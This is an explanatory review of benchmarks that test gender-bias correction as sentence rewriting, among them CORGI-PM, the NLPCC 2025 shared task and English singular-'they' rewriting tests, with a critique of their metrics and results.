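# Evaluating gender debiasing of language models as a sentence-correction task: protocols, metrics and the risk of changing meaning

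## What does it mean to test debiasing as sentence correction?

Language models learn gender bias from the text they train on, and people also write biased sentences themselves. In the research literature, "debiasing" can therefore mean either changing a model so that it behaves with less bias or changing a text to remove its bias. Sentence correction is debiasing in the second sense. A sentence-correction benchmark (a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule) gives a language model a gender-biased sentence, and the model has to return a version that removes the bias and otherwise says the same thing. *Overview of the NLPCC 2025 Shared Task* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the phrase "sentence correction task" for a Chinese competition. Other groups call much the same exercise neutralizing, gender rewriting or gender-inclusive proofreading.

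Take a sentence that once stood in Wikipedia: "A lead programmer usually spends his career mired in obscurity." It comes from a collection of about 180,000 sentence pairs, before and after an editor's correction, that Pryzant, Diehl Martinez and colleagues (2019), in *Automatically Neutralizing Subjective Bias in Text*, gathered from the site's edit history. The word "his" presupposes that lead programmers are men. Suppose three systems return these outputs:

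- "A lead programmer usually spends his career mired in obscurity."
- "A lead programmer usually spends her career mired in obscurity."
- "Lead programmers often spend their careers mired in obscurity."

The untouched sentence keeps the meaning but fails as a correction. The version with "her" also fails, because it still assigns a sex to a person whose sex is unknown. Doughman and Khreich (2022), in *Gender Bias in Text*, label sentences of this type as biased whichever of the two pronouns they contain. The recast sentence, which is the Wikipedia editor's own correction, succeeds, but it also changes "usually" to "often", which slightly weakens the claim and has nothing to do with gender. The number of changed words is a poor guide to whether a correction works, since replacing "his" with "their" would also have been a one-word edit and would have solved the problem.

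In this task, the source is the biased sentence the model receives, and the reference is a human-written correction that a scorer compares with the model's output. A word-overlap score, such as BLEU or ROUGE-L, measures how many words and word sequences the output shares with the reference. A control sentence needs no correction, and a good system returns it unchanged. Doughman and Khreich give an example: "John, a programmer, always carries his laptop to work." Here "his" refers to a particular man, so the gender is factual and a correction should keep it.

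The source and reference usually share most of their words, so a system that changes nothing can score well. In Pryzant and colleagues' test, returning the source unchanged earned a BLEU score of 91.33 out of 100.

### Three places where bias can sit

A sentence can be biased in how it refers to a person. The standard case is the masculine generic, which Doyen and Todirascu (2025), in *GeNRe*, define as a masculine word meant to cover a mixed group or someone of unknown gender. They cite a German experiment in which people asked to name a celebrity were more likely to name a man when the question used a masculine generic. English examples include generic "he" and words like "chairman". In French, articles, adjectives and participles agree with the noun, so a masculine generic makes them masculine too. Doyen and Todirascu's system replaces masculine generics with collective nouns, so "les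 lecteurs assidus" (avid readers, masculine) becomes "le lectorat assidu" (the avid readership).

Masculine generics are fairly easy to correct without changing what the writer wanted to say about programmers or readers. Deciding whether a masculine form is generic is harder, since, as *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) notes, it may refer to a particular person or to everyone in a group. A benchmark that presents single sentences leaves out the context that would often show which is meant.

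Bias can also come from a stereotyped description. One of Doughman and Khreich's examples is "The event was kid-friendly for all the mothers working in the company." The word "mothers" implies, without stating it, that childcare is women's business. The obvious repair is "parents", which is right if fathers work there too, but that isn't clear from the sentence. Sometimes a correction has to keep the person's gender and change the description. *From Pink and Blue to a Rainbow Hue!*, by Singh, Ghosh and colleagues, presents an English corpus of 5,230 sexist sentences with neutral revisions. In one of them, a "soured woman" who "needs a man in her life" becomes a woman who is unhappy and "may need support". The revision keeps the pronoun "she" and most of the first clause but removes the writer's advice.

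The third place is an asserted belief about women or men. An example from the same corpus is "Women can't park," which a human revised to "Some individuals struggle with parking." The revision is harmless and surely true, but it isn't what the writer claimed. The bias in the programmer sentence was an assumption within a statement about something else, whereas here the bias is the statement itself, so it is unclear what "the same meaning without the bias" would be. Singh and colleagues nonetheless define their task as removing gendered language or stereotypes while retaining the overall context and meaning.

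The organizers of a 2026 competition at LT-EDI, a workshop on language technology and inclusion, dealt with this by splitting the work into two subtasks. *IHLC at LT-EDI 2026* (Rajeev P and Jagadeeshan, 2026) describes the first as covering rewrites such as changing "fireman" to "firefighter". The second covered overt claims such as "Women are not good at math" and called for a counter-narrative, a polite reply that answers the claim. This seems the more honest way to treat asserted beliefs, but it no longer involves correcting the sentence.

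Researchers also disagree about what makes such a sentence biased. Rajeev P and Jagadeeshan's system turned "Boys are careless" into "People of all gender identities lack awareness and responsibility." They count this as a failure because the insult remains and now applies to everyone, so the sentence is still biased. Yet in Singh and colleagues' corpus, the approved revision of "Chicks just aren't that funny" is "Some people just aren't that funny", which also keeps the negative judgement. The word "some" makes this revision much milder than the first, but the standards still differ. Rajeev P and Jagadeeshan treat the negative trait itself as part of the bias, while the corpus revision treats the bias as tying the trait to a gender. A system could therefore do well by one standard and badly by the other.

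### Four possible outcomes

An output can remove the bias or leave it in, and it can preserve the rest of the meaning or change it. This gives four possible outcomes, shown here with the programmer sentence. The two outputs in the right-hand column are invented for illustration.

| | Meaning kept | Meaning changed |
|---|---|---|
| **Bias removed** | Lead programmers often spend their careers mired in obscurity. | Lead programmers often become famous. |
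| **Bias left** | A lead programmer usually spends his career mired in obscurity. | A lead programmer usually becomes famous for his work. |

Only the top-left cell is a success. The version with "her" belongs in the bottom-left cell with the unedited sentence, because "meaning" here covers what the sentence says apart from the bias, and that has not changed.

Human raters can fill in such a grid directly. In *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (2026), raters answer one yes-or-no question about whether the core meaning survives and another about whether the output expresses only the intended gender, which may be female, male or neutral. The guidelines allow small additions and omissions, so the change from "usually" to "often" would pass, though a stricter rater might mark it down.

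The grid adds the joint success rate, the share of sentences in which a system both removes the bias and keeps the meaning. Separate averages don't determine this rate. If a system removes the bias from 80% of sentences and keeps the meaning in 80%, it may have done both in anywhere from 60% to 80% of them. The LT-EDI rewriting subtask averages three scores: one for removing gender assumptions, one for neutral wording, and one for quality, which combines fluency with preserved meaning. Rajeev P and Jagadeeshan's entry received 80% on each, but we can't calculate from those figures how many sentences were right in every respect.

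Outputs that remove the bias but change the meaning often look like good corrections. From "Girls are bad at science", Rajeev P and Jagadeeshan's system produced "People of all gender identities can excel in STEM fields", which more or less contradicts the original. They classify this as a trade-off between removing bias and staying faithful to the source, the most common problem in their manual analysis (25 of 47 outputs). But the system was writing for the counter-narrative subtask, which calls for contradicting the claim, so the same output can be a fair answer there and a failure as a sentence correction.

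### Testing a skill or testing an association

Most well-known tests of gender bias in language models check for associations the model has absorbed, without having it correct anything.

One common method compares word probabilities. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, so a tester can compare how likely "doctor" is after "He is a" and after "She is a". In an example from *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2018), the log probabilities are −9.72 and −9.77, which makes "doctor" about 5% more likely after "He is a". "Nurse" is slightly more likely after "She is a". CrowS-Pairs, a widely used benchmark, tests whether a model gives a stereotyped sentence a higher probability than a near-identical one that goes against the stereotype (*DebiasRAG*, 2026). StereoSet offers a stereotyped, an anti-stereotyped and an irrelevant way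 to complete a template such as "Girls tend to be more [BLANK] than boys." According to *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026), an unbiased model would prefer the stereotype over its opposite about 50% of the time.

Pronoun resolution is another way to test debiasing. *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (2018) introduced the Winogender sentences, each containing a person identified by occupation, another participant and a pronoun that refers to one of them. The right answer is the same whether the pronoun is "he" or "she". Human readers agreed with the intended answer on 718 of 720 sentences, so a system that changes its answer when the pronoun changes gender is probably relying on a stereotype about the job.

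Sentence correction tests what a model can do to a text on request. The model is told that something needs fixing, usually in a sentence someone else wrote. A model that leans towards "he" for doctors could still make the edit well, while one with evenly balanced pronoun probabilities might rewrite clumsily. Pryzant and colleagues called their task "neutralizing" to distinguish it from work that removes bias from a model's internal representations.

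A newer test shows that results can depend heavily on what the model is asked to do. For *ProText*, Kotek, Sonnenberg and colleagues (2026) had people write 640 short English texts, then had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrite them in a journalistic or a more humorous style. The instructions did not tell the models to avoid gender bias. Where a text gave no pronoun for a person, the models often supplied one, and for stereotyped nouns it followed the stereotype. A social worker of unstated gender became "her" and "the nice lady". The outputs date from April 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about current models, but the design can be reused to test models on rewriting, as in sentence correction, without telling them to watch for bias.

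None of this makes association tests the better measure. *Textual Entailment is not a Better Bias Metric than Token Probability* (2025) cites earlier findings that probability scores may not reflect how a model behaves in use, and that many test sentences are ambiguous or make no sense. Sentence correction at least examines text the model writes.

### Where the task comes from

Sentence correction developed partly from attempts to balance training data. Lu and colleagues added a copy of each training example with the gendered words swapped, such as "he" for "she" and "actor" for "actress", with exceptions for names like Queen Elizabeth. For one pronoun-resolution system, this cut their measure of occupational bias by 66% without hurting accuracy. The method balances the collection as a whole, so a sentence about a programmer and "his" career can stay if the same sentence with "her" is also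 included. Sentence correction is stricter, because each output has to be free of bias on its own. Swapping is still used as a test in itself, for example in *MORPHOGEN* (2026), where models rewrite first-person sentences in French, Arabic and Hindi into the opposite gender.

The idea of making a small repair and leaving everything else alone comes from grammatical error correction. Alhafni, Habash and Bouamor (2022), in *User-Centric Gender Rewriting*, describe an earlier Arabic system that treated gender rewriting as error correction, and 68% of its mistakes came from leaving gendered words unchanged. In their own corpus, 46% of the 80,326 sentences contain no gendered words and should be copied exactly, so a system can also err by changing too much. The analogy with grammar is limited because competent speakers mostly agree on whether a verb matches its subject but agree much less on whether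 a sentence is sexist.

The practice of scoring style and content separately comes from text style transfer, the task of changing a text's style while keeping its content. *Text Style Transfer for Bias Mitigation using Masked Language Modeling* (2022) treats "biased" and "neutral" as two styles. It measures the share of texts that a trained classifier judges to have switched style, their similarity to the original, and their fluency. The classifier was about 85% accurate on the bias data, so its errors carry over into the first score. Treating bias as a style also assumes that it can be removed without changing the content, which fits "his career" better than "Women can't park", where the claim itself is biased.

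Pryzant and colleagues' 2019 Wikipedia corpus combined real source sentences, human corrections, and a task definition that calls for an output as close in meaning as possible to the input. Gender was a small part of it. In a hand-labelled sample of 500 pairs, 11.7% involved presuppositions about any demographic group, and most of the rest concerned loaded wording or doubtful claims. A benchmark for gender bias therefore needed its own sentences and corrections, which Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) supplied for Chinese with the corpus *CORGI-PM*.

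## How does the Chinese benchmark CORGI-PM work, and how have systems scored?

CORGI-PM is a corpus of Chinese sentences in which every biased sentence comes with a human correction. Zhang and colleagues released it in January 2023 with three tasks: detecting whether a sentence is gender-biased, classifying the type of bias, and correcting the sentence to remove the bias, which they call "mitigation".

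People wrote the corrections in CORGI-PM because automatically swapping gendered words often produces nonsense. For example, one sentence in the corpus tells a woman that, however strong she is, she is still a woman. Replacing "woman" with "man" makes little sense and doesn't make the sentence neutral.

### Finding and labelling the sentences

Most Chinese sentences contain no gender bias, so Zhang and colleagues first had to find likely candidates. They used word embeddings, which represent each word as a vector (a list of numbers) so that words with similar uses have similar vectors. Subtracting the vector for "he" from the vector for "she" gives a direction that runs from male to female. The bias score of a word $w$ is the dot product of its vector with that direction:

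$$\text{score}(w) = \vec{w} \cdot (\vec{she} - \vec{he})$$

A word's score is positive if it leans towards "she" and negative if it leans towards "he". The further the score is from zero, the stronger the association. In the Chinese models examined, "motherly" and "choreographer" leaned female, while "robust" and "fitness instructor" leaned male.

The researchers collected words with strong scores and pulled out every sentence that contained one. They then scored whole sentences in the same way, grouped them by keyword, and kept those that passed an overall threshold and ranked high enough in their group. Ranking within groups presumably stopped a few common keywords from filling the corpus. The researchers also used equal numbers of male-related and female-related keywords.

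About four in five sentences in the corpus are not biased. These are useful for testing detection because they contain the same sort of gendered vocabulary as the biased ones. However, the method can easily miss a biased sentence that has no strongly gendered word. One of the two main text sources, SlguSet, was also an odd choice. Zhao, Du and colleagues had selected its 20,000 sentences from print media because they were gender-unbiased (*Construction of Chinese Sentence-Level Gender-Unbiased Data Set and Evaluation of Gender Bias*, 2021). Zhang and colleagues don't report how many of their biased sentences came from it.

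Six annotators, three women and three men, then labelled the candidates. All were native speakers, had a bachelor's degree and had read research on gender bias. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that choosing only highly educated people may have skewed the judgements. In the first round, the annotators could leave out any sentence they were unsure about, and in the second they checked one another's work and discarded contradictory cases. This makes the labels more consistent but removes many sentences on which reasonable people would disagree, so the benchmark is probably easier to agree on than everyday text.

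Zhang and colleagues report a corpus of 32.9k sentences, of which 5.2k are biased and 22.5k are not. Those add up to 27.7k, which is 5.2k short of the total. The gap matches the number of biased sentences, so the total probably includes the corrected version of each one as a separate sentence.

The annotators sorted the biased sentences into three types:

- AC: stereotyped activities and career choices.
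- DI: stereotyped descriptions and inductions, meaning what the writer infers about someone from their gender.
- ANB: openly expressed stereotyped attitudes, norms and beliefs.

A sentence can belong to several types at once. The 516 biased sentences in the validation set (used to check a system before the final test) have 875 labels in total, or about 1.7 each. The ANB label applies to 306 of them, so roughly 60% express a belief or norm about women or men. These sentences raise the same difficulty as "Women can't park", which a benchmark made up mostly of generic pronouns would largely avoid.

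### How the annotators corrected them

Zhang and colleagues asked the annotators to keep the original meaning but vary their wording where they could. These instructions matter for scoring because the corrections serve as references.

CORGI-PM's annotators could handle a biased sentence in three main ways. They could replace a gendered pronoun with a neutral one, and in practice they did the same with nouns, changing "cleaning auntie" to "cleaner", for example. They could also replace a gendered adjective with a neutral one of similar meaning, such as changing "handsome" to "good-looking". If neither would work, they could leave the sentence unchanged and add a comment disagreeing with it. They could combine these methods, and they also deleted some pronouns and replaced gendered comparisons.

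The added comment is the strangest of these corrections because it leaves the biased statement unchanged and follows it with a rebuttal. Unlike the LT-EDI competition, CORGI-PM groups these comments with ordinary rewrites. When the reference adds a comment, a system that only rewords the sentence will match it poorly, even if the rewording is good. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Li and colleagues, who describe the corpus again in their 2025 overview, report how many corrections contain a comment.

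Corrections are longer than their sources on average. In the training set, the mean length rises 16%, from 85.8 to 99.8 characters. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the annotators needed more conjunctions and longer descriptions to preserve the meaning, since biased expressions are often compact. Li and colleagues mention the added comments as another cause. The increase is only 9% in the validation set and 6% in the test set, and neither group explains the difference. If comments are less common in the test set, a system that learned from the training set how often to add them would add too many.

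The agreement figures are also hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues report agreement among three annotators of 0.935 on whether a sentence is biased, 0.802 on the type of bias, and 0.987 on the corrections, but they don't name the statistic. For the two labelling tasks, it could be one of several standard measures that compare how often people choose the same label with how often they would do so by chance. The 0.987 for corrections can't mean that the annotators wrote the same thing, because three people who each rewrite an 85-character sentence, under instructions to vary their wording, will almost never do that.

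Perhaps each annotator marked the others' corrections as acceptable or not. The figure would then mean that the annotators nearly always approved of one another's work, which would be good evidence that the references are valid. It would not show whether other corrections are also valid, which matters a great deal for a score that compares an output with a single reference.

### The first scores, from 2023

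Zhang and colleagues tested four versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. They fine-tuned the three smaller ones, Ada, Babbage and Curie, on the biased sentences and their human corrections. They tested the largest, Davinci, zero-shot, giving it no examples from the corpus, only the instruction "Eliminate the gender bias contained in the sentence."

People then rated the outputs for gender bias and coherence on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely biased, or extremely fluent).

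| Model | Parameters | Training on the corpus | Mean bias rating | Mean coherence rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davinci | 175 billion | None | 0.96 | 5.25 |
| Ada | 350 million | Fine-tuned | 1.13 | 5.98 |
| Babbage | 1.3 billion | Fine-tuned | 0.69 | 6.32 |
| Curie | 6.7 billion | Fine-tuned | 1.20 | 6.21 |

Two of the average bias ratings, 0.96 and 0.69, are impossible if the lowest grade is 1. A scale from 0 to 6 wouldn't fit either, because two of the coherence ratings are above 6. The numbers would fit a scale from 0 to 7, or a calculation that counted missing answers as zero, but Zhang and colleagues mention neither. The ratings may still rank the models correctly, but it would be unwise to rely much on their size.

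If we take the order at face value, fine-tuning helped with fluency, since all three fine-tuned models beat Davinci on coherence. The effect on bias is mixed. Babbage did better than Davinci, but Ada and Curie did slightly worse. Zhang and colleagues emphasize the Babbage result, which they take as a sign that their corpus can provide strong supervision for this task, but Ada's and Curie's results on bias don't support that conclusion.

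A larger gap in the design is that the raters weren't asked about meaning, so an output could get the best possible ratings while saying something quite different from the source. "Lead programmers often become famous" would have done very well because it is fluent and unbiased. The raters also graded the human corrections, mixed in with the models' outputs so that nobody knew which was which, but the published results don't include the ratings of the human corrections. Without them, or ratings of the original biased sentences, we can't tell how much bias the models removed or how close they came to the annotators.

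Zhang and colleagues also noticed that Davinci edited cautiously, mostly changing only pronouns and adjectives. As a result, it scored far higher than the fine-tuned models on BLEU but far lower than most of them on ROUGE-L, so which model looked best depended on the overlap score used.

### The 2025 competition

Two years later, the corpus was used for a shared task (an open competition on common data) at NLPCC, a conference on natural language processing and Chinese computing. The organizers, Li and colleagues, kept the three tasks and ranked the correction systems by the average of their BLEU, METEOR and ROUGE-L scores, which measure word overlap with a reference sentence. An output identical to its reference would score 1.

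| Team | Correction score |
|---|---|
| ZZU-NLP | 0.294 |
| Team0071 | 0.293 |
| YNU-HPCC | 0.293 |
| Prompt | 0.288 |
| IR901 | 0.271 |
| Cloud Lab | 0.265 |
| MAP-Neo (organizers' baseline) | 0.091 |

The organizers conclude from these low scores that correcting bias is harder than detecting it, where the best system scored 0.850, but the two scores are not comparable. The detection score, F1, combines how many of the biased sentences a system finds with how often it is right when it flags one. The correction score is an average of measures of how closely a system's wording matches the annotator's, so a good correction in different words can score 0.3. To show that the systems did badly, Li and colleagues would need to score a second person's corrections against the same references, and they report no such comparison. If a careful human also scored about 0.3, the systems would already be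 scoring about as high as can be expected in practice.

They also don't report a score for returning every sentence unchanged, so we don't know how many of these teams beat that baseline. Their own baseline, the open language model MAP-Neo, is too weak to substitute for it. The corpus contains 22.5k unbiased sentences that could have served as controls, but the correction task is defined to use only biased ones, so it doesn't penalize systems that would also rewrite unbiased sentences.

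The overview describes the same kind of human evaluation as in 2023, with the same 7-point scale, but reports no human ratings for the competition entries. The published ranking therefore does not directly measure whether any team's outputs were less biased than the source sentences or kept their meaning.

The differences between the top scores are also very small, and whether they mean anything depends partly on the size of the test. *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025), by Wu, Cai and colleagues, who competed as Cloud Lab, lists 200 test sentences for correction, as does the winning team. Li and colleagues mention only 100 additional samples per task, which they supplied because the original test sentences had been public since 2023 and models might have seen them in training. For detection, the two figures can be reconciled, because the results Wu and colleagues list fit a test of 100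 biased and 100 unbiased sentences. But every source sentence in the correction task is biased, so the same explanation would give 100 sentences there and doesn't account for the reported 200.

The test's 200 sentences are too few to separate the leading teams. If the final score is roughly an average over sentences, ZZU-NLP's lead of 0.001 over the runner-up amounts to 0.2 points across the test, which a somewhat closer match on one sentence would have erased. Its lead of 0.006 over the fourth team amounts to 1.2 points, which could come from chance on a couple of sentences.

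The usual measure of this is the standard error, which estimates how much a result would vary with a different sample of sentences. Li and colleagues give neither confidence intervals nor scores for individual sentences, so calculating it requires a guess about how much the difference between two systems varies from sentence to sentence. If the standard deviation of that difference is 0.1, the standard error of the average difference over 200 sentences is 0.1/√200, or about 0.007, which is larger than the gap between first and fourth place. Establishing a lead of 0.001 would take around 40,000 sentences. On the same guess, the gap of 0.023 between first and fifth is probably real, and the gap between the baseline and every other system certainly is.

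When Wu and colleagues changed only their system's temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each word, its correction score moved from 0.394 to 0.393 to 0.392. These figures are much higher than the system's official 0.265, probably because they show ROUGE-L alone, for which the official result was also 0.394. This minor change of settings moved the score by as much as the gap between first and second place, so it seems fair to treat the top four as tied.

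### Inside two of the systems

ZZU-NLP and Cloud Lab both fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba with about 7 billion parameters. Both used LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones, so fine-tuning needs much less computing power.

Cloud Lab's approach was the simpler one. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the human corrections, using a prompt with instructions to act as a literary master and to replace, rephrase or comment as needed. The prompt also included the type of bias in the sentence so that the model could tailor its correction. At test time, the type came from the team's own classifier, whose F1 score was only 0.453, so the prompt must often have included a wrong type or left out a right one. Wu and colleagues don't report results without this information, so it isn't clear whether it helped or hurt.

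ZZU-NLP added a second stage of training. Cheng, Zan and colleagues (2025) describe the steps in *Detection, Classification, and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Large Language Models*.

Training began with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model reads a biased sentence and learns to predict the annotator's correction word by word. This teaches the model what corrections look like, but the examples include no bad corrections.

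They then built a set of contrasting pairs. The good half of each pair was the human correction, and the bad half was a faulty rewrite that they had GPT-4 produce on purpose. The faults were of three kinds:

- The bias stays and the meaning changes.
- The bias goes, but the meaning still changes.
- The meaning stays, but so does the bias.

These are the three ways a correction can fail when bias and meaning are judged separately. This training design is more careful than the competition's own scoring, which doesn't distinguish between the three failures.

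In the last step they trained the model on the pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method for making a model favour one answer over another. It minimizes this loss, a number that falls as the model learns the preference:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(r_w - r_l)\big)\big], \qquad r_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x)}$$

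Here $x$ is the prompt with the biased sentence, $y_w$ is the human correction and $y_l$ is GPT-4's bad rewrite. The model being trained, $\pi$, gives the probability of an answer, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference model, normally a copy of the model from before this stage. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, $\beta$ controls how closely the model stays to the reference, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs.

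The fraction in $r_i$, where $i$ is either $w$ or $l$, measures how much more likely an answer has become since training began. At the start, the fraction is 1 for both answers, so $r_w$ and $r_l$ are 0 and the loss is −log(0.5), or about 0.693. If training then doubles the probability of the human correction and halves that of the bad rewrite, the loss falls to about 0.626 with $\beta$ at 0.1, a value chosen here for illustration. The loss depends only on the difference between $r_w$ and $r_l$, so the model can also reduce it by making the bad rewrite much less likely without making the human correction any more likely.

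### Better correction or closer imitation?

Cheng and colleagues compared their system with several alternatives on the 516 validation sentences. They name BLEU as their metric, but their official BLEU score on the test set was only 0.013, so the validation scores are more likely to be the organizers' average of three scores.

| System | Validation score |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, zero-shot | 0.218 |
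| GPT-4o, zero-shot | 0.259 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuning only | 0.248 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, DPO on a different bias dataset (BiasDPO) | 0.223 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, guided by a reward model | 0.269 |
| Full system without the extra data | 0.265 |
| Full system | 0.286 |

The full system beats GPT-4o, a much larger model, by 0.027, a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance with 516 sentences. A small model with the right training may correct bias better than GPT-4o, or it may have learned how these six annotators write, including when they add a comment and how they phrase it. GPT-4o was given no examples of their work.

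The results for the extra data suggest imitation. To enlarge their training set, Cheng and colleagues added a random sample from CORGI-PM, the corpus the competition's data came from. Without that sample, the score falls from 0.286 to 0.265, and the lead over GPT-4o shrinks from 0.027 to 0.006, so most of the advantage depends on seeing more of the same corpus. They don't mention excluding the validation sentences from the sample. If some were included with their corrections, the model had already seen some of the validation answers, and 0.286 is too high. This wouldn't affect the official test score if the test sentences were all new.

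The BiasDPO result is also consistent with this. BiasDPO uses the same kind of preference training, also to reduce bias, but on a dataset from another source, and its score of 0.223 is barely above the untrained model's. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to a poor fit between the dataset and the task, which is plausible, since learning to give less biased answers isn't the same as learning to rewrite sentences. But a model trained this way could also have become better at avoiding bias while gaining almost nothing on a score that measures closeness to the annotators' wording.

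The preference pairs also confound quality with authorship, because a human annotator always wrote the good answer and GPT-4 always wrote the bad one. The model can therefore lower its loss by learning to tell good corrections from bad ones or by learning to tell the annotators' style from GPT-4's, and either would raise its overlap with the references. Having GPT-4 write some of the good answers, or people write some of the bad ones, would have helped to separate the two.

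The annotators' corrections are mostly sensible, so a model that learns to imitate them will presumably remove a good deal of bias. Even the bad corrections, which rewrite the sentence but leave the bias in place, discourage the model from returning the source unchanged. But in the 2023 ratings, two of the three models trained on these corrections were rated worse on bias than the one that wasn't. Closer imitation looks like the better explanation for the lead over GPT-4o. Blind human ratings of both systems' outputs, for bias and for meaning, would settle the question, but Cheng and colleagues report none, and their error analysis covers only the classification task.

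### Since the competition

No one seems to have published CORGI-PM correction scores for models released in 2026. The strongest general model with a known score is still GPT-4o, from 2024, and the highest-scoring systems are fine-tuned models of about 7 billion parameters. A current model might well write better corrections than any of these without scoring higher, if its wording differs from the annotators'.

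*Cross-Lingual Probing and Community-Grounded Analysis of Gender Bias in Low-Resource Bengali* (2026) uses sentences from CORGI-PM for translation into Bengali and for training a classifier to detect bias. Earlier, in *Akal Badi ya Bias*, Hada, Diddee and colleagues (2024) translated a random sample of 100 sentences into Hindi and found that only 33% were still gender-biased and usable in an Indian context. Some of the loss is due to the translation software, whose output they found stiff and detached from context. The rest suggests that many of the stereotypes in the corpus are specific to China. If so, a system's score on CORGI-PM may not indicate how well it would do in other languages, even if it can be used in them.

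## How do rewriting tests in English, German, Arabic and French work?

Many sentences in CORGI-PM express a belief about women or men, so two careful people could correct the same one quite differently. Tests in English, German, Arabic and French mostly avoid this problem because they deal only with gendered wording, such as a "he" that could mean anyone. In *The Shared Task on Gender Rewriting* (Alhafni, Habash and colleagues, 2022), two annotators rewrote 500 Arabic sentences, and their versions were identical for 96.2% of them. With so little disagreement, it makes sense to compare a system's output with a single reference.

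The task itself differs from language to language:

| Language | What the system has to do | Test sentences | Control sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Turn "he" and "she" into singular "they" | 500 to 3,167 per test set | 500, in one benchmark |
| German | Use forms that mention all genders | 1,200 | 300 |
| Arabic | Write four versions, for each combination of male or female speaker and listener | 7,318 in total | 2,818 of the total |
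| French | Replace masculine plurals with collective nouns | 500 | None reported |

Only the English and French tests involve gender-neutral rewriting in the strict sense. The German test requires adding marks of gender, and the Arabic test requires swapping genders. The conventions of each language determine which kind of change counts as an improvement. In Polish, *dyrektor* is the masculine word for "director", and *Integrating gender inclusivity into large language models via instruction tuning* (2025) recommends the feminine *dyrektorka* for a woman in that job. An English editor, by contrast, would usually change "actress" to "actor".

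### English: singular "they"

*They, Them, Theirs* (Sun, Webster and colleagues, 2021) introduced one of two English benchmarks from that year, a set of 500 sentences from Twitter, Reddit, news articles, film quotes and jokes. Half have masculine pronouns and half have feminine ones, and each comes with a human-checked neutral version. For example, "His dream is to be a fireman when he grows up" becomes "Their dream is to be a firefighter when they grow up." The paper's systems take no written instruction because they only do this kind of rewriting.

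The main score is word error rate, the number of words that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn the output into the reference, divided by the number of words in the reference. In the fireman sentence, four of the 11 words have to change, so an unchanged copy would have an error rate of 36%. Most sentences have fewer gendered words for their length, and the average error rate for unchanged copies in this test is 12.4%.

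Much of the work is simple replacement. "He" and "she" always become "they", and a short word list covers nouns like "fireman". Verb agreement is harder. "He grows" has to become "they grow", but "his dream is" keeps its "is" because the verb's subject is "dream". A system therefore has to find the subject of every verb to change the right ones.

The other hard case is a pronoun with two possible replacements. "Her" becomes "their" in "This is her pen" but "them" in "This pen belongs to her." "His" can become "their" or "theirs", and "he's" can become "they're" or "they've".

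Sun and colleagues first wrote a set of rules for these cases. Their program uses a parser, which analyses the grammar of a sentence, to find the verbs whose subject is "he" or "she". For an ambiguous pronoun, it writes each possible version and keeps the one to which GPT-2, an early language model, assigns the highest probability. The researchers then applied the rules to 15 million gendered sentences from Wikipedia and trained a small neural network on the results. In about 30% of the training pairs, the two sentences were identical, so the network also learned when to leave a sentence unchanged.

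Vanmassenhove, Emmery and Shterionov (2021), in *NeuTral Rewriter*, used a similar method with different tools. They used a parser for the ambiguous pronouns and an off-the-shelf grammar checker for the verbs, then trained a network on about 2.3 million Reddit sentences that their rules had rewritten. They tested it on film subtitles, other Reddit posts, and WinoBias+, a set of artificial sentences about people in various jobs.

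The first row below is from Sun and colleagues, and the others are from Vanmassenhove and colleagues. All figures are word error rates, so lower is better.

| Test set | Sentences | Unchanged | Rules | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five mixed sources | 500 | 12.40% | 0.63% | 0.99% |
| WinoBias+ | 3,167 | 8.76% | 0.06% | 0.00% |
| Film subtitles | 500 | 14.09% | 0.45% | 0.18% |
| Reddit | 500 | 11.02% | 0.52% | 0.02% |

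A system's error rate means little without the rate for unchanged sentences, which shows how much there was to change. One way to combine the two is to calculate the share of the original difference that the system removed:

$$\text{share removed} = 1 - \frac{\text{WER}_{\text{system}}}{\text{WER}_{\text{unchanged}}}$$

On this measure, Sun and colleagues' rules completed 95% of the rewriting, and Vanmassenhove and colleagues' network completed about 99% on film subtitles.

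The remaining mistakes are mostly small. Sun and colleagues' rules turned "She sings in the shower and dances in the dark" into "They sing in the shower and dances in the dark", although their network got both verbs right. Nearly half of the network's mistakes involved spaces, emojis and other rare symbols. In 4,167 sentences, Vanmassenhove and colleagues counted 14 errors by their network, five of them in verb agreement, and 88 by their rules, including "They are worked" for "He's worked". Small models had more or less solved this task by 2021, so it is no longer useful for telling good systems apart.

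Sun and colleagues also found more mistakes on feminine sentences than on masculine ones. One reason is that "her" is ambiguous in a way that "him" isn't. Another is that about 70% of the gendered Wikipedia sentences were masculine, so the network was trained on fewer examples of "she" and "her".

Even in a test this simple, the score depends on choices unrelated to gender bias. Amrhein, Schottmann and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Biased Models to De-bias Text*, later rescored the English systems. They preferred "themself" as the neutral form of "himself", but Vanmassenhove and colleagues had used "themselves", so they converted one to the other to compare outputs fairly. They also counted punctuation marks separately from words and corrected occasional mistakes in the references. After these changes, the error rate for Sun and colleagues' unchanged sentences fell from 12.40% to 10.72%.

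### What the English scores leave out

Sun and colleagues limited their task to sentences about one person because "they" can be confusing when there are several. WinoBias+ includes sentences about more than one person, such as "The laborer handed the application to the editor because she wanted the job." If "she" becomes "they", the sentence can also mean that both of them wanted the job. The network got a perfect score on this set because it made the expected replacements, but the references contain the same ambiguity, so the score doesn't measure any loss of clarity.

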